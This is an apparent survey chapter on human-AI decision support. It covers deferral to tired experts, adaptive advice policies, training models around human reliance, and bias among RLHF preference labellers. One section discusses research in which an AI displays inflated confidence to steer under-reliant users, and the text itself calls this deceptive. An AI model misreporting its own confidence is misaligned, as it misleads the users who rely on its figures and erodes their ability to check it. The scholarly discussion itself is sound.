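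The recurrent network was also less reliable when sessions ran longer than in training. Over ten extra steps, with worker 54 performing 10 points worse than at the end of the usual session, the network was 1.6 points less accurate than the system that ignored time. The timetable, which kept using its last deferral output, was 0.2 points more accurate than that system. On this evidence, the timetable is the better first choice for a developer whose staff have a regular daily pattern.

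The chest X-ray experiment used a collection of 224,316 images and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over the working week. Each system's score was the probability that it ranked a random image with a given finding above a random image without it, averaged over 14 findings. The system that ignored time within each day scored 0.792, the recurrent network 0.836 and the timetable 0.837. With a simulated emergency radiologist, the same three systems scored 0.774, 0.806 and 0.807.

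These gains depend on the amplified drift. The researchers multiplied the first radiologist's variation within each day by six, which by the rough formula above could make the benefit of tracking 36 times as large, though limits on the simulated accuracy would reduce that figure. At her best moments, the system's score came close to 1 for some findings on which the classifier was weak. The X-ray result shows that the method can exploit a large drift, but it doesn't provide an estimate of what a hospital would gain.

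The recurrent network gained 1.4 points with the invented hate-speech moderator whose accuracy steadily declined, 1.3 with the one who warmed up and then tired, and 0.9 with the one who improved with practice. It did beat the timetable for all three, but by only 0.1 to 0.5 points.

### Learning while people come and go

Both of these systems are trained in advance with simulated people, who can answer as many cases as the training requires. A hospital or moderation team cannot get that many answers from its staff, who also change shifts, leave and join. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) propose a system that learns from its decisions as it works.

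Each round has the same steps:

1. A case arrives, together with a list of the people who are available.
2. The system gives a score to every possible label and every available person, and normally picks the option with the highest score. With a small probability, it picks one of the options at random instead.
3. It finds out whether the chosen option was right, and what consulting the person cost. It doesn't find out what anyone else would have answered, or the correct label if its own was wrong.
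4. It adjusts the scores.

The random choices are called *exploration*. Without them, the system could settle early on one person and never discover that another is better. It also has to correct for trying some options more often than others. If it picks an option with a probability of one in 20, it gives the result 20 times the weight. This makes the estimates right on average but also makes them vary more.

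Dang and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the total loss from mistakes and consultations beyond that of the best fixed strategy. They prove that expected regret over *T* cases grows no faster than *T* to the power of ⅔. The bound on average regret per case therefore halves whenever the number of cases grows eightfold.

The proof assumes that the scores are weighted sums of the inputs, and that a single set of weights can do as well as the best weights chosen for each case. The second assumption is a strong one when people's skills drift. If the inputs include the time, fixed weights could follow a steady decline, but it would be harder for them to follow a person who gets worse before lunch and better after it. If no single set of weights can follow the changes, the best fixed strategy may itself be poor, so doing well compared with it is no longer reassuring.

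To test the method under drift, the researchers used 100,000 news stories on four topics, with three simulated experts. Each expert knew two topics perfectly and guessed on the others, and their knowledge gradually shifted to different topics. Each was available about 70 per cent of the time at first, and their availability also drifted. The system's accuracy rose during the run, and the experts were usually right about the stories it sent them. But Dang and colleagues report no comparison with a system that ignores drift. The system was also learning to classify the stories itself, so its accuracy could have risen even if it tracked the experts' changes poorly.

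The researchers' numerical comparison kept people's skill and availability fixed. Three simulated experts labelled CIFAR-10 images that the researchers had made grainy with random noise. The experts' labels came from real people, with errors added. The system got 65.2 per cent right, compared with 61.5 per cent for a simple method that used a classifier when it was at least 50 per cent confident and otherwise picked an expert at random.

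However, the system sent about 95 per cent of the images to people, compared with 55 per cent for the rival. The accuracies that Dang and colleagues report for each expert imply that the system was right on only about one in seven of the few images it labelled itself, while the rival's classifier was right on nearly nine in ten of those it kept. So the new method had learned which expert to ask, but not when to label an image itself. Using the rival's classifier when it is confident, and the new method to choose among the experts otherwise, would probably beat both.

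### When nobody sees the person recover

If a system learns about a person only from the cases it gives them, it can't detect that they have improved once it stops giving them cases. Suppose the classifier is right 85 per cent of the time and a person's accuracy falls from 92 per cent to 78. The system records the extra mistakes and stops deferring to them. Their accuracy returns to 92 per cent after a lunch break, but the system gets no new answers from them, so it goes on keeping the cases. The system would soon correct an overestimate of their accuracy, because it would still be giving them cases and recording their mistakes.

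The same can happen to a person whose accuracy never changes. A system might estimate accuracy from the person's last ten answers and defer to them only if at least nine were right. A person who is right 92 per cent of the time will make two or more mistakes in 19 per cent of sets of ten. They will eventually have such a set, and the system will never defer to them again.

In practice the blind spot is usually partial, because a classifier is unsure of some cases and still hands those over. The system therefore keeps getting some information about the person's accuracy, but from hard cases, on which people also tend to do worse. If it doesn't adjust for difficulty, it will underestimate the person's accuracy and give them even fewer cases.

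Mou and colleagues point out that their system could fail to detect a recovery, but this didn't happen in their tests. In the five steps after a temporary dip in accuracy, its lead over the system that ignored time was back to normal. But a dip lasted only a tenth of the session, and the network had already learned the person's usual pattern, which would lead it to resume deferring. A worker who had been ill for a month, or had just been retrained, would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues' system avoids this problem only because it uses no feedback, which also means it can't detect an unexpected decline.

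As a remedy, Mou and colleagues suggest exploration, in which the system occasionally defers to the person to check their accuracy, but they didn't test it. If the person is still 78 per cent accurate and the classifier is 85 per cent accurate, each exploratory case adds 0.07 mistakes on average. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 42 of these cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a recovery to 92 per cent. If the person hasn't recovered, those 42 cases add about three mistakes in total.

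The bigger problem is that exploration is slow. If the system explores in one case out of 20, it needs 840 cases to collect 42 answers, which takes about four days in a department that reads 200 scans a day. A system that acted on weaker evidence could be faster, but not fast enough to catch a recovery after lunch. Exploration can show whether someone has improved since last month, but to track changes within a day, the developer needs a learned daily pattern or some other sign of tiredness.

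Late feedback makes this worse. With worker 454, delivering the results only every ten steps cut the benefit of feedback from 0.36 points to 0.15. Reversing 30 per cent of the results at random cut it only to 0.27, so these errors did less harm than the delay. A biopsy result that arrives two weeks after the scan, for example, comes too late to adjust for how tired the radiologist was that afternoon.

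Probes solve part of the problem, because their results are immediate and no patient depends on them. But each probe takes as long as a real case and may add to the fatigue it is meant to measure. Another way to reduce the mistakes caused by exploration is to choose cases on which the person seems almost as accurate as the classifier. If the classifier is 79 per cent sure and the person's estimated accuracy is 78 per cent, asking the person adds only about one mistake per hundred cases.

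The exploration in Dang and colleagues' method would be harder to accept in a hospital, because it chooses at random among labels as well as people. In the news experiment, half of the choices were random for the first 400 stories, 10 per cent at the 10,000th and 3 per cent at the 100,000th, or about 6,100 random choices in all. Even with all three experts available, three of the seven options were wrong labels, so random choices alone would mislabel at least about 2,600 stories. That may be tolerable for news, but a hospital should not give patients random diagnoses. A medical system could limit its exploration to choosing which qualified person reads the scan.

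The declining exploration rate is also poorly suited to drift. Exploring less over time makes sense if the system is learning facts that stay true, but a person can tire or recover at any time. A constant rate would keep the same chance of detecting such changes, but the developer would have to keep accepting the losses from exploration.

### Taking cases away from a tired person

When a person tires, all of these methods can let the model decide more cases. Mou and colleagues warn that this reduces human oversight if the model is wrong. The deferral rule assigns a case to the classifier when the classifier is *estimated* to be more accurate than the person, and that estimate comes from the same system that then decides the case.

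Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, and the classifier's true accuracy on some images falls from 85 to 70 per cent while its stated confidence stays the same. The system would still send these images to a rested radiologist who is 92 per cent accurate, and she would get most of them right. If she tires and her accuracy falls to 78 per cent, the system leaves the images to the classifier, although she would still be right more often. The person most likely to notice that something is wrong with the new images then no longer sees them.

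Mou and colleagues recommend that people remain able to override the model. This helps only if they see the cases the model decides itself, and in a deferral system they normally don't. If they have to review all of those cases, the system no longer saves them any work, and they are again checking a mostly accurate AI for rare mistakes while tired.

A better safeguard would be for a rested person to review a random sample of the cases the system keeps, however confident the classifier is. If the answers are reliable, about 42 cases would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 85 to 70 per cent. The lower limit on the person's workload in Zhang and colleagues' method isn't enough on its own, because the system still chooses which cases the person gets and can meet the limit without ever handing over those on which it is confidently wrong.

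Concern about oversight is a reason to apply the remedy carefully, not to leave tired people in charge. A person at 78 per cent accuracy makes nearly three times as many mistakes as at 92 per cent, and a tired person may miss the model's errors anyway. Where other staff are available, the system could send the case to a rested colleague instead of deciding it itself. Mou and colleagues suggest extending their method to do this, with a separate record for each person. They also warn that an employer could use these records to monitor workers, and recommend using them only to decide when to defer.

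## Changing the advice to suit the person

Instead of taking cases away from a person, a developer can leave every decision with them and change what the system shows.

### What a system can show

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked people to choose exercises for fictional clients. Daniel, for example, is a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. One set of exercises is pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the other is running, dancing and rope skipping. Suppose the AI prefers the first set because pilates improves flexibility. The system could:

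- recommend the first set and give the reason;
- give the reason without recommending either set;
- show the recommendation only if the person asks for it;
- wait for the person's first answer, then show the recommendation;
- show the recommendation and allow more time;
- show nothing.

Showing nothing may seem a waste of a good model, but advice can lower a person's accuracy. In the model by Tejeda and colleagues described earlier, a person who would be right alone with probability *θ* switches to the AI's answer in a share *r* of disagreements. If the AI is right with probability *c*, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, seeing the advice changes the person's accuracy from *θ* to

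*θ* + *r*(*c* − *θ*).

Advice therefore helps when the AI is more likely to be right than the person. In those cases a deferral system would have the AI decide, which gives the full benefit, whereas showing the person the advice gives only a share *r* of it.

The condition is different for someone who can tell good advice from bad. If they switch in a share *r₁* of disagreements when the AI is right and *r₀* when it is wrong, their accuracy changes by

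*c*(1 − *θ*)*r₁* − (1 − *c*)*θr₀*.

Suppose two people are each right 70 per cent of the time alone, and the AI is right 60 per cent of the time. The first person switches to the AI's answer in 80 per cent of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, and seeing the advice lowers their accuracy by 8 percentage points. The second switches in 80 per cent of disagreements when the AI is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong, and their accuracy rises by 9 points. If a developer shows both people the same thing, one of them will be less accurate than they could be.

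### Thinking before seeing the advice

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, or make some effort to get it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call this *cognitive forcing* and compare three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. The designs made participants give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or click to see it. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw a recommendation and explanation straight away.

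The remedy had two drawbacks. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that let its staff choose would probably end up with the least effective one. The remedy also mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys thinking hard, so the people least inclined to check advice got the least help.

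Asking for a first answer can have a third drawback, because someone who has committed to an answer may keep it when the AI is right. When the AI is accurate, as in the thousand cases, a small rise in under-reliance can outweigh a large fall in over-reliance, and the final decisions could be worse.

Giving people more time is a milder version of the same idea, but it did little by itself in the anchoring experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. Participants did much better without the AI's answer when the AI was unsure and wrong, though a system that hid all its unsure answers would also hide some right ones.

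### A policy learned from 142 people

If the best form of help depends on the person and the case, a developer needs a rule for choosing it, called a *policy*. Buçinca, Swaroop and their co-authors used *reinforcement learning*, which finds a policy by estimating how much reward each action brings in each situation. They describe the situation, or *state*, by five facts:

- whether the person's need for cognition is high or low;
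- which of four concepts decides the question (exercise intensity, the client's goal, a medical condition or safety);
- whether the AI's recommendation is right or wrong;
- whether the person has been right on more or less than 60 per cent of earlier questions about that concept;
- whether the person did well or badly on three opening questions without help.

The concept has four possible values and the other facts have two each, which makes 64 states. In each state the system can take one of four actions: show nothing, show only an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or offer both on request. The reward for each question is

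(1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*,

where *p* is 1 if the person answers the question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answer a test question about the same concept correctly without help. Setting *λ* to 0 rewards only accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

The researchers gave 142 online participants 33 questions each, 24 of them with some form of help. A kinesiology expert decided the right answers. A quarter of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and these came with explanations that were true but irrelevant. For example, a wrong recommendation that Daniel go running might come with the explanation that running makes him exert himself as much as he can. Within each block of 12 questions, a participant got the same form of help, chosen almost at random, for every question on a given concept. The test after the block could then measure what that form of help had taught them.

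*Q-learning* turns these records into a table with a value, *Q*, for every action in every state. After each recorded question, the value of the action taken moves a little towards what happened:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward, *α* is the step size, and max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor *γ* sets how much future rewards count. If an action has a value of 0.60, the person answers correctly, *α* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0, the value rises to 0.64. The finished policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.

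Buçinca and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning because it can account for how help given now affects later behaviour. But they set *γ* to 0 for the accuracy policy, so that policy ignores later effects. Each value is then a kind of average of how often people in that state answered correctly with that form of help. Their learning policy did look ahead, with a *γ* of 0.99, but was the less successful of the two, so the experiments provide little evidence that planning ahead helps.

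The table is also large for the amount of data. It has 256 combinations of state and action, and 142 people answering 24 questions each give an average of about 13 answers per combination. For states where the AI is wrong, the average is about seven. That is enough to find large differences between forms of help, but the choice between two similar forms will often depend on who happened to take part.

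The accuracy policy mainly followed a simple pattern. When the AI was right, it mostly showed the recommendation with its explanation, or the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, it showed nothing to people with a high need for cognition, and either showed nothing or offered help on request to people with a low one. Offering wrong advice on request to people with a low need for cognition was almost as safe as hiding it, because in the data they had clicked to see the advice only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people with a high need.

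### Better answers, but little more learning

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new people. The first experiment had 316 participants, and the AI was wrong on 6 of the 21 questions with help. The second had 964 participants and more comparisons, and the AI was wrong on 4 of the 15 questions with help. The table shows the percentage of these questions that people answered correctly, grouped by participants' need for cognition (NFC).

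| What people saw | First, high NFC | First, low NFC | Second, high NFC | Second, low NFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75 | 70 | 75 | 77 |
| Learning policy | 66 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Policy for both goals | – | – | 72 | 73 |
| Recommendation and explanation every time | 67 | 65 | 69 | 67 |
| Explanation every time | – | – | 69 | 70 |
| Random form of help | – | – | 68 | 68 |
| AI alone | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |

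In both experiments, the accuracy policy did significantly better than showing a recommendation and explanation every time, for people with a high need for cognition and for people with a low need. It also produced complementarity, but for the high group in the first experiment and the low group in the second. The random policy did no better than fixed advice, so the gain did not come just from varying the advice.

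However, the policy used information that no real system has about whether the AI was right on each question. There were only two sets of exercises to choose from, so a system with that information could score 100 per cent by recommending the other set whenever the AI was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that giving the policy this information is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the experiment simple.

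In the first experiment, people answered about 63 per cent of questions wrongly when they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation. People with a high need for cognition got about 41 per cent wrong with no help. By a rough calculation, hiding wrong recommendations would therefore raise accuracy by about 22 points on 6 of the 21 questions, or 6 points overall. The actual gains were 8 and 5 points, so knowing which recommendations were wrong could account for nearly all of the improvement.

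A real system would have to rely on its own confidence instead. Suppose it hides 60 per cent of its wrong recommendations and mistakenly hides 20 per cent of its right ones. Hiding the wrong ones raises people's accuracy by about 3.8 percentage points. Hiding the right ones lowers it by about 2.9, because people in the experiment were right roughly 79 per cent of the time with right advice and 59 per cent without any. The gain falls from 6 points to 1. Before trying this policy, a developer should check how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

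Learning was much harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition scored 66 per cent on the final test after using the learning policy, significantly more than the 56 per cent scored after using the accuracy policy. But people who saw a recommendation and explanation every time scored 64 per cent, so the accuracy policy may have reduced learning, rather than the learning policy increasing it. People with a high need for cognition learned about the same amount whatever they saw.

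The second experiment had a longer test, and the difference disappeared. People with a low need for cognition scored 62 per cent after either policy. Those with a high need had the lowest average after the learning policy (60) and the highest after random help (65), though these differences could easily be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too few questions to learn from, and that hardly anyone has found forms of help that teach well. The training data may also explain the result, because the learning reward for each form of help came from a single test question per person and concept.

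People were also poor judges of how much they had learned. In the second experiment, those with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more from the accuracy policy and the policy for both goals than from most of the alternatives, but their test results showed no such advantage. So developers can't rely on satisfaction surveys to measure whether an assistant teaches its users anything.

Showing explanations alone did seem to teach people with a low need for cognition. In the second experiment, those who saw only explanations scored 66 per cent on the final test, compared with 58 per cent for those who also saw recommendations. But the explanation-only group also made more mistakes on questions where the AI was wrong. This fits poorly with the theory behind cognitive forcing, that people over-rely on AI because they don't think. These people seem to have thought about the explanation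 and been misled by it. For example, someone who reads that running makes Daniel exert himself learns a fact about running, and may choose running for that reason even though Daniel wants to be more flexible.

### Fitting the help to over-reliance

A questionnaire measures a person's need for cognition, which only loosely predicts how they will use a particular AI. Swaroop and colleagues instead adapted the help to each person's measured over-reliance. In their second study, 526 people prescribed medicines to fictional aliens, the same task as in the first. After two probes, which took about six minutes, the system classified each person as an over-relier or not.

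The researchers had used earlier data to work out a policy for each group. Over-reliers saw the AI's recommendation only when the AI was confident. Everyone else saw it on every puzzle. They usually saw it immediately, but if the puzzle was easy and the AI was confident, they had to give a first answer before seeing it. Making over-reliers answer first was never the best choice.

The study compared this fitted policy with giving each group the other group's policy, always showing the recommendation immediately, and choosing the help at random. The table shows how many points people's accuracy was above or below the AI's, and their average time per puzzle.

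| Policy | Over-reliers: accuracy | Over-reliers: time | Others: accuracy | Others: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | +3 | 33 s | +5 | 51 s |
| Other group's | −3 | 38 s | +8 | 40 s |
| Immediate advice | −3 | 31 s | +9 | 44 s |
| Random | −10 | 39 s | +9 | 49 s |

The fitted policy clearly helped people who over-relied on the AI. It did not improve accuracy for the others, and they were slower with it than with two of the alternatives. Across all participants, the differences in accuracy were not significant.

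The table also suggests a simpler policy of hiding unsure advice from everybody, with no probes and no classification. When the others got this policy, which was meant for the over-reliers, they were 8 points more accurate than the AI and took the least time. Weighted by group size, people would be nearly 6 points more accurate than the AI, compared with 4 under the fitted policy. The difference may be chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated system. In this study too, the AI was unsure exactly when its answer was wrong, which exaggerates the benefit of hiding unsure advice.

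Swaroop and colleagues investigated why their policy had slowed down the more careful group. In the first study, these people received a random mixture of help for ten minutes. They seem to have learned to start from the AI's answer and verify it, accepting only 22 per cent of its wrong recommendations in the second half. In the second study, careful people who kept getting random help behaved similarly, accepting 18 per cent. Those who moved to the fitted policy after the probes accepted 41 per cent. Some of them checked the AI's answers, some copied them, and some ignored them and worked slowly.

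The researchers found this pattern by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. But they assigned people to the policies at random and classified them all in the same way, so differences between the people under each policy probably don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that random help sometimes leaves people to solve a puzzle alone, while the policy fitted to this group never does, so people given that policy may have got out of the habit of working alone.

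Hiding bad advice could have a similar effect. Careful people accepted 61 per cent of the recommendations that were adequate but not the best available when the system hid advice it was unsure of, and 51 per cent under the policy fitted to them. It makes sense for people to check less when nearly everything they see is good, but they are then less prepared for the system's confident mistakes.

Any policy learned from old records may stop suiting people once it changes how they use the AI. Swaroop and colleagues learned their policy from records of people who had seen a mixture of types of help, then used it with people who soon saw only the types it selected. The second group learned to use the AI differently, so the records no longer matched their behaviour. Developers have to test a policy on people who are used to it, and may have to learn a new one from how those people behave.

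### Learning about one person at a time

Another approach is to start with no records and learn what helps each person as they work. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues built a system called Modiste to do this in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2025). Modiste treats choosing the form of help as a *contextual bandit* problem, a simpler kind of reinforcement learning in which each choice affects only the current case. For a new case, one version finds the most similar cases the person has already seen and calculates the person's error rate on them with each form of help. It picks the form with the lowest error rate, with some allowance for trying the others.

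The researchers tested Modiste on two tasks. In the first, 30 people named the animals in 100 images, alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had damaged the images so that the model was useful for some animals and the summary for others. In the last ten images, people using one version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than people with any fixed form of help. In the second task, 50 people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and American foreign policy, with or without answers from GPT-3.5, a language model. Modiste did no better than always showing the model's answers.

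The image task is weak evidence for fitting help to individuals, because the best help depended mainly on which animal was in the picture. Modiste beat a single policy pooled from ten other people, but each condition had only five people. The knowledge questions were a fairer test, since people differ in how much biology they know, and personalisation didn't raise average accuracy there. Current language models would outperform most people on all four subjects, so there is even less to gain from hiding the models' answers.

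The system can't learn much about anyone from sixty questions. With four subjects and two forms of help, each combination gets seven or eight answers. If the better form makes someone right 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 60 per cent, a system that goes by these answers picks the better form about four times in five. If the rates are 75 and 70 per cent, it picks the better form less than 60 per cent of the time, though a wrong choice then makes little difference. Modiste also assumes that the person stays the same, so it would have to relearn these rates if the person tired or improved.

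*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2023) presents an algorithm that takes account of the person's own judgement of a case and offers advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this selective advice than with advice on every case. They also responded better to the advice they got, which suggests that an adviser who advises less often can be more persuasive. Unlike Modiste, the algorithm learns how people in general use advice, so it doesn't have to start again with each new user.

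### Training the model around the person

All these systems choose how to present a given model's answers. A developer can also train a different model, one that is accurate where people will listen to it. Mahmood and colleagues assume that people keep their own answer when their confidence in it, *C*, is above some threshold, and otherwise take the AI's. The threshold varies, and *F*(*C*) is the probability that it is below *C*. The expected number of mistakes on a case is therefore

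*F*(*C*) × (person's error) + [1 − *F*(*C*)] × (model's error).

Training can't change the first part, so the developer should weight each training case by 1 − *F*(*C*). If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the weight is 1 − *C*. A mistake on an image where people are 30 per cent confident then counts seven times as much as one where they are 90 per cent confident.

To test this, the researchers used images of five easily recognised objects, such as a church or a parachute, and five breeds of dog. To estimate how confident people were about each image, they had 206 people label a sample and treated agreement between them as a sign of confidence. They then gave 130 other people advice from either a standard model or one trained with the new weights.

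| Images | People alone | Standard model: alone / with person | Weighted model: alone / with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% / 82% | 63% / 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% / 55% | 71% / 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% / 68% | 67% / 75% |

The weighted model did worse than the standard one when each worked alone, but it was a better adviser. People ignored its poor advice about churches and parachutes and used its better advice about dogs. People advised by the weighted model did better than either model alone, though they beat the standard model by only 2 points. Those advised by the standard model did worse than that model alone.

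The method makes most sense when a model can't be good at everything. Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both models early because a fully trained model would have been so accurate that people had little to add. The method also deliberately leaves some human mistakes uncorrected. When people are confident but wrong, they will ignore the AI whatever it recommends, so the model gets little reward for being right in those cases.

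A model built around people's behaviour also depends on that behaviour continuing. If users became complacent and accepted every answer, accuracy would be 67 per cent with the weighted model and 73 per cent with the standard one. If they accepted a share of answers without looking and treated the rest as they did in the experiment, the weighted model would be better only while that share was below about 54 per cent. A developer who uses such a model therefore has to keep measuring how much people rely on it, because people who stop checking would also accept its answers in the cases where it is weakest.

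### Showing more confidence than the model has

Some people have the opposite problem and give good advice too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to correct this by changing the confidence that the AI displays. They trained a model on thousands of records of how people responded to advice, then used it to choose the confidence level that should lead to the best final answers. This often meant making the AI look surer than it was. In tests on four tasks with hundreds of people, the altered confidence levels improved people's final judgements.

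The anchoring model from earlier shows why this can work. Suppose someone raises the AI's odds to the power *β*, with *β* equal to one half. If the AI is 75 per cent confident, its odds are 3 to 1, but this person acts as though they were 1.7 to 1. To correct for this, the system can show

(true odds)^(1/*β*),

which is 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. The person takes the square root and arrives at 3 to 1. If their own evidence favours the other answer by 2 to 1, they now follow the AI, as they should. With the honest figure, they would have overruled it.

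The obvious objection is that this is deceptive, because the system reports 90 per cent confidence when its actual estimate is 75 per cent. A doctor might repeat the figure to a patient deciding about surgery, or use it to decide against a second test. The altered figure corrects one decision by one person, but it is wrong for other uses like these.

The best reply is that communication should leave people with true beliefs. Every display influences people, and a developer who prints "75 per cent" knowing that they will hear something like 63 is also misinforming them, in a sense. This reply has some force if everyone discounts the advice by the same amount. In practice they don't, so a developer who inflates the figure improves decisions on average but misleads the people who were using the advice properly. For example, someone who takes the figure at face value, and whose own evidence favours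 the other answer by 4 to 1, should overrule an AI with true odds of 3 to 1. If they are shown inflated odds of 9 to 1, they will follow the AI instead.

Showing someone a false figure also differs from hiding advice, because they have no reason to ask for the true figure. When a recommendation is hidden, they know they haven't seen one and can ask for it if the system allows.

People who learn how their cases turn out will eventually notice that the AI's stated confidence is exaggerated. If answers marked "90 per cent" are right 75 per cent of the time, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 33 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the exaggeration. A daily user could see that many within a week. If people then read "90" as 75 and still give the AI half the weight it deserves, the exaggeration no longer corrects their under-reliance. The developer could exaggerate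 further, but people would learn to allow for that too. They might also stop believing figures that the developer has not altered, including a warning that the AI is unsure.

Telling people about the adjustment would remove the deception, but they could then correct for the adjustment. A more honest way to reduce under-reliance is to show people their own record. For example, the system could tell a radiologist that she overruled it in 40 similar cases last year and that it was right in 28 of them. This may persuade her less than an inflated figure would, but she would find it accurate if she checked.

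## Learning from labellers whose judgements are biased or drifting

When the person is a labeller, the developer has to decide what to learn from the labeller's choices as well as how to change the advice.

### From comparisons to scores

To train a reward model on comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects the scores of two answers with the choice between them. The usual rule is the *Bradley-Terry* formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

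probability that a labeller prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp[*r*(B) − *r*(A)]).

Equal scores give a 50 per cent probability that a labeller prefers A, and a lead of 1.1 for A gives 75 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If many labellers compare the same two answers and a share *p* of them prefer A, the gap between the scores settles at ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

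The formula also covers pairs that nobody has compared. If 75 per cent of labellers prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, the two gaps of 1.1 add up to 2.2, so 90 per cent should prefer A to C.

This works if each answer has a single score that holds for every labeller at all times, and if labellers disagree only by chance. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. If a fifth of the labels are random, a 75 per cent preference for A shrinks to 70 per cent and the score gap falls from 1.1 to 0.85, but A stays ahead. Other departures are worse. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer. A single score per answer can't represent that, or a labeller who prefers A in the morning and B in the evening.

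### When strained labellers reverse the lesson

Suppose that rested labellers prefer A to B with probability 0.62 and strained labellers with probability 0.27. If 40 per cent of the labels come from strained people, the share that favours A is

0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.48.

The reward model therefore learns to score B slightly higher than A, although most of the labels came from rested people, who prefer A. This happens once strained people supply more than about 34 per cent of the labels.

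The usual test of a reward model is how often it agrees with fresh labels. This test would not reveal the problem if the fresh labels came from the same mix of people, because a model that favours B would agree with 52 per cent of them and a model that favours A would agree with 48 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that labellers' states could distort training in this way. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model.) They propose a hypothesis and an audit plan but do not measure an effect. They suspect that people under sustained strain come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support over replies that move on to advice. The strain might come from other work, such as moderating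 violent material, or from distressing conversations in the comparison task itself. The evidence that such work is stressful comes mostly from content moderators, with little from people who compare chatbot answers.

The audit would measure this style in models' replies to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. A pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. It could show that the style becomes stronger during preference training, but not that strained labellers caused it. A direct test would check whether individual labellers' preferences shift as they see more distressing material, but only the companies that employ them have the records needed. Even then, a change in the mix of tasks might explain any shift.

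Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use milder numbers than the example above. If a fifth of labels come from strained people, whose preference for an answer is 15 percentage points higher, the overall preference moves by only 3 points, say from 50 to 53 per cent. That widens the gap in scores by 0.12. Further training can magnify a small gap, however. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high scores with a penalty *λ* for moving away from its original behaviour. With ideal training, an extra gap of Δ*r* multiplies the odds of giving one answer rather than the other by

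exp(Δ*r*/*λ*).

If *λ* is 0.1, the extra 0.12 multiplies these odds by 3.3. Real training never reaches this ideal exactly, so the effect on an actual chatbot could be smaller or larger.

### Why more labels don't help

In the example with the 48 per cent preference, collecting more labels makes things worse. A still wins the majority 46 per cent of the time with five independent labels, but almost never with 10,000.

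Labels also carry less information than their number suggests when labellers make the same mistakes. If *n* labellers' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent labellers. For 20 labellers and a correlation of 0.2 this is 20/4.8, or about four. Hiring more people barely helps, because no number of labellers with that correlation is worth more than five independent ones.

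Finding people who don't share the same conditions helps more. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to about 48 independent labellers. In groups of ten, the same 1,000 people would be equivalent to 526. This assumes the correlation comes from the group, through its managers or schedule, and not from something all 1,000 have in common.

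Collecting more labels doesn't reduce a bias that all the labellers share. If each labeller's mark for an answer varies by about one point, averaging the marks of 20 independent labellers reduces the random error to 0.22 points. If the labellers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging reduces it only to 0.49 points. If every labeller also marks long answers half a point too high, averaging leaves that half point in place in both cases.

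### Is there a preference to measure?

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that the labeller has a preference to report. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in two public datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, they rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot. The researchers paired very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

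By this standard, 20 per cent of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36 per cent in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words.

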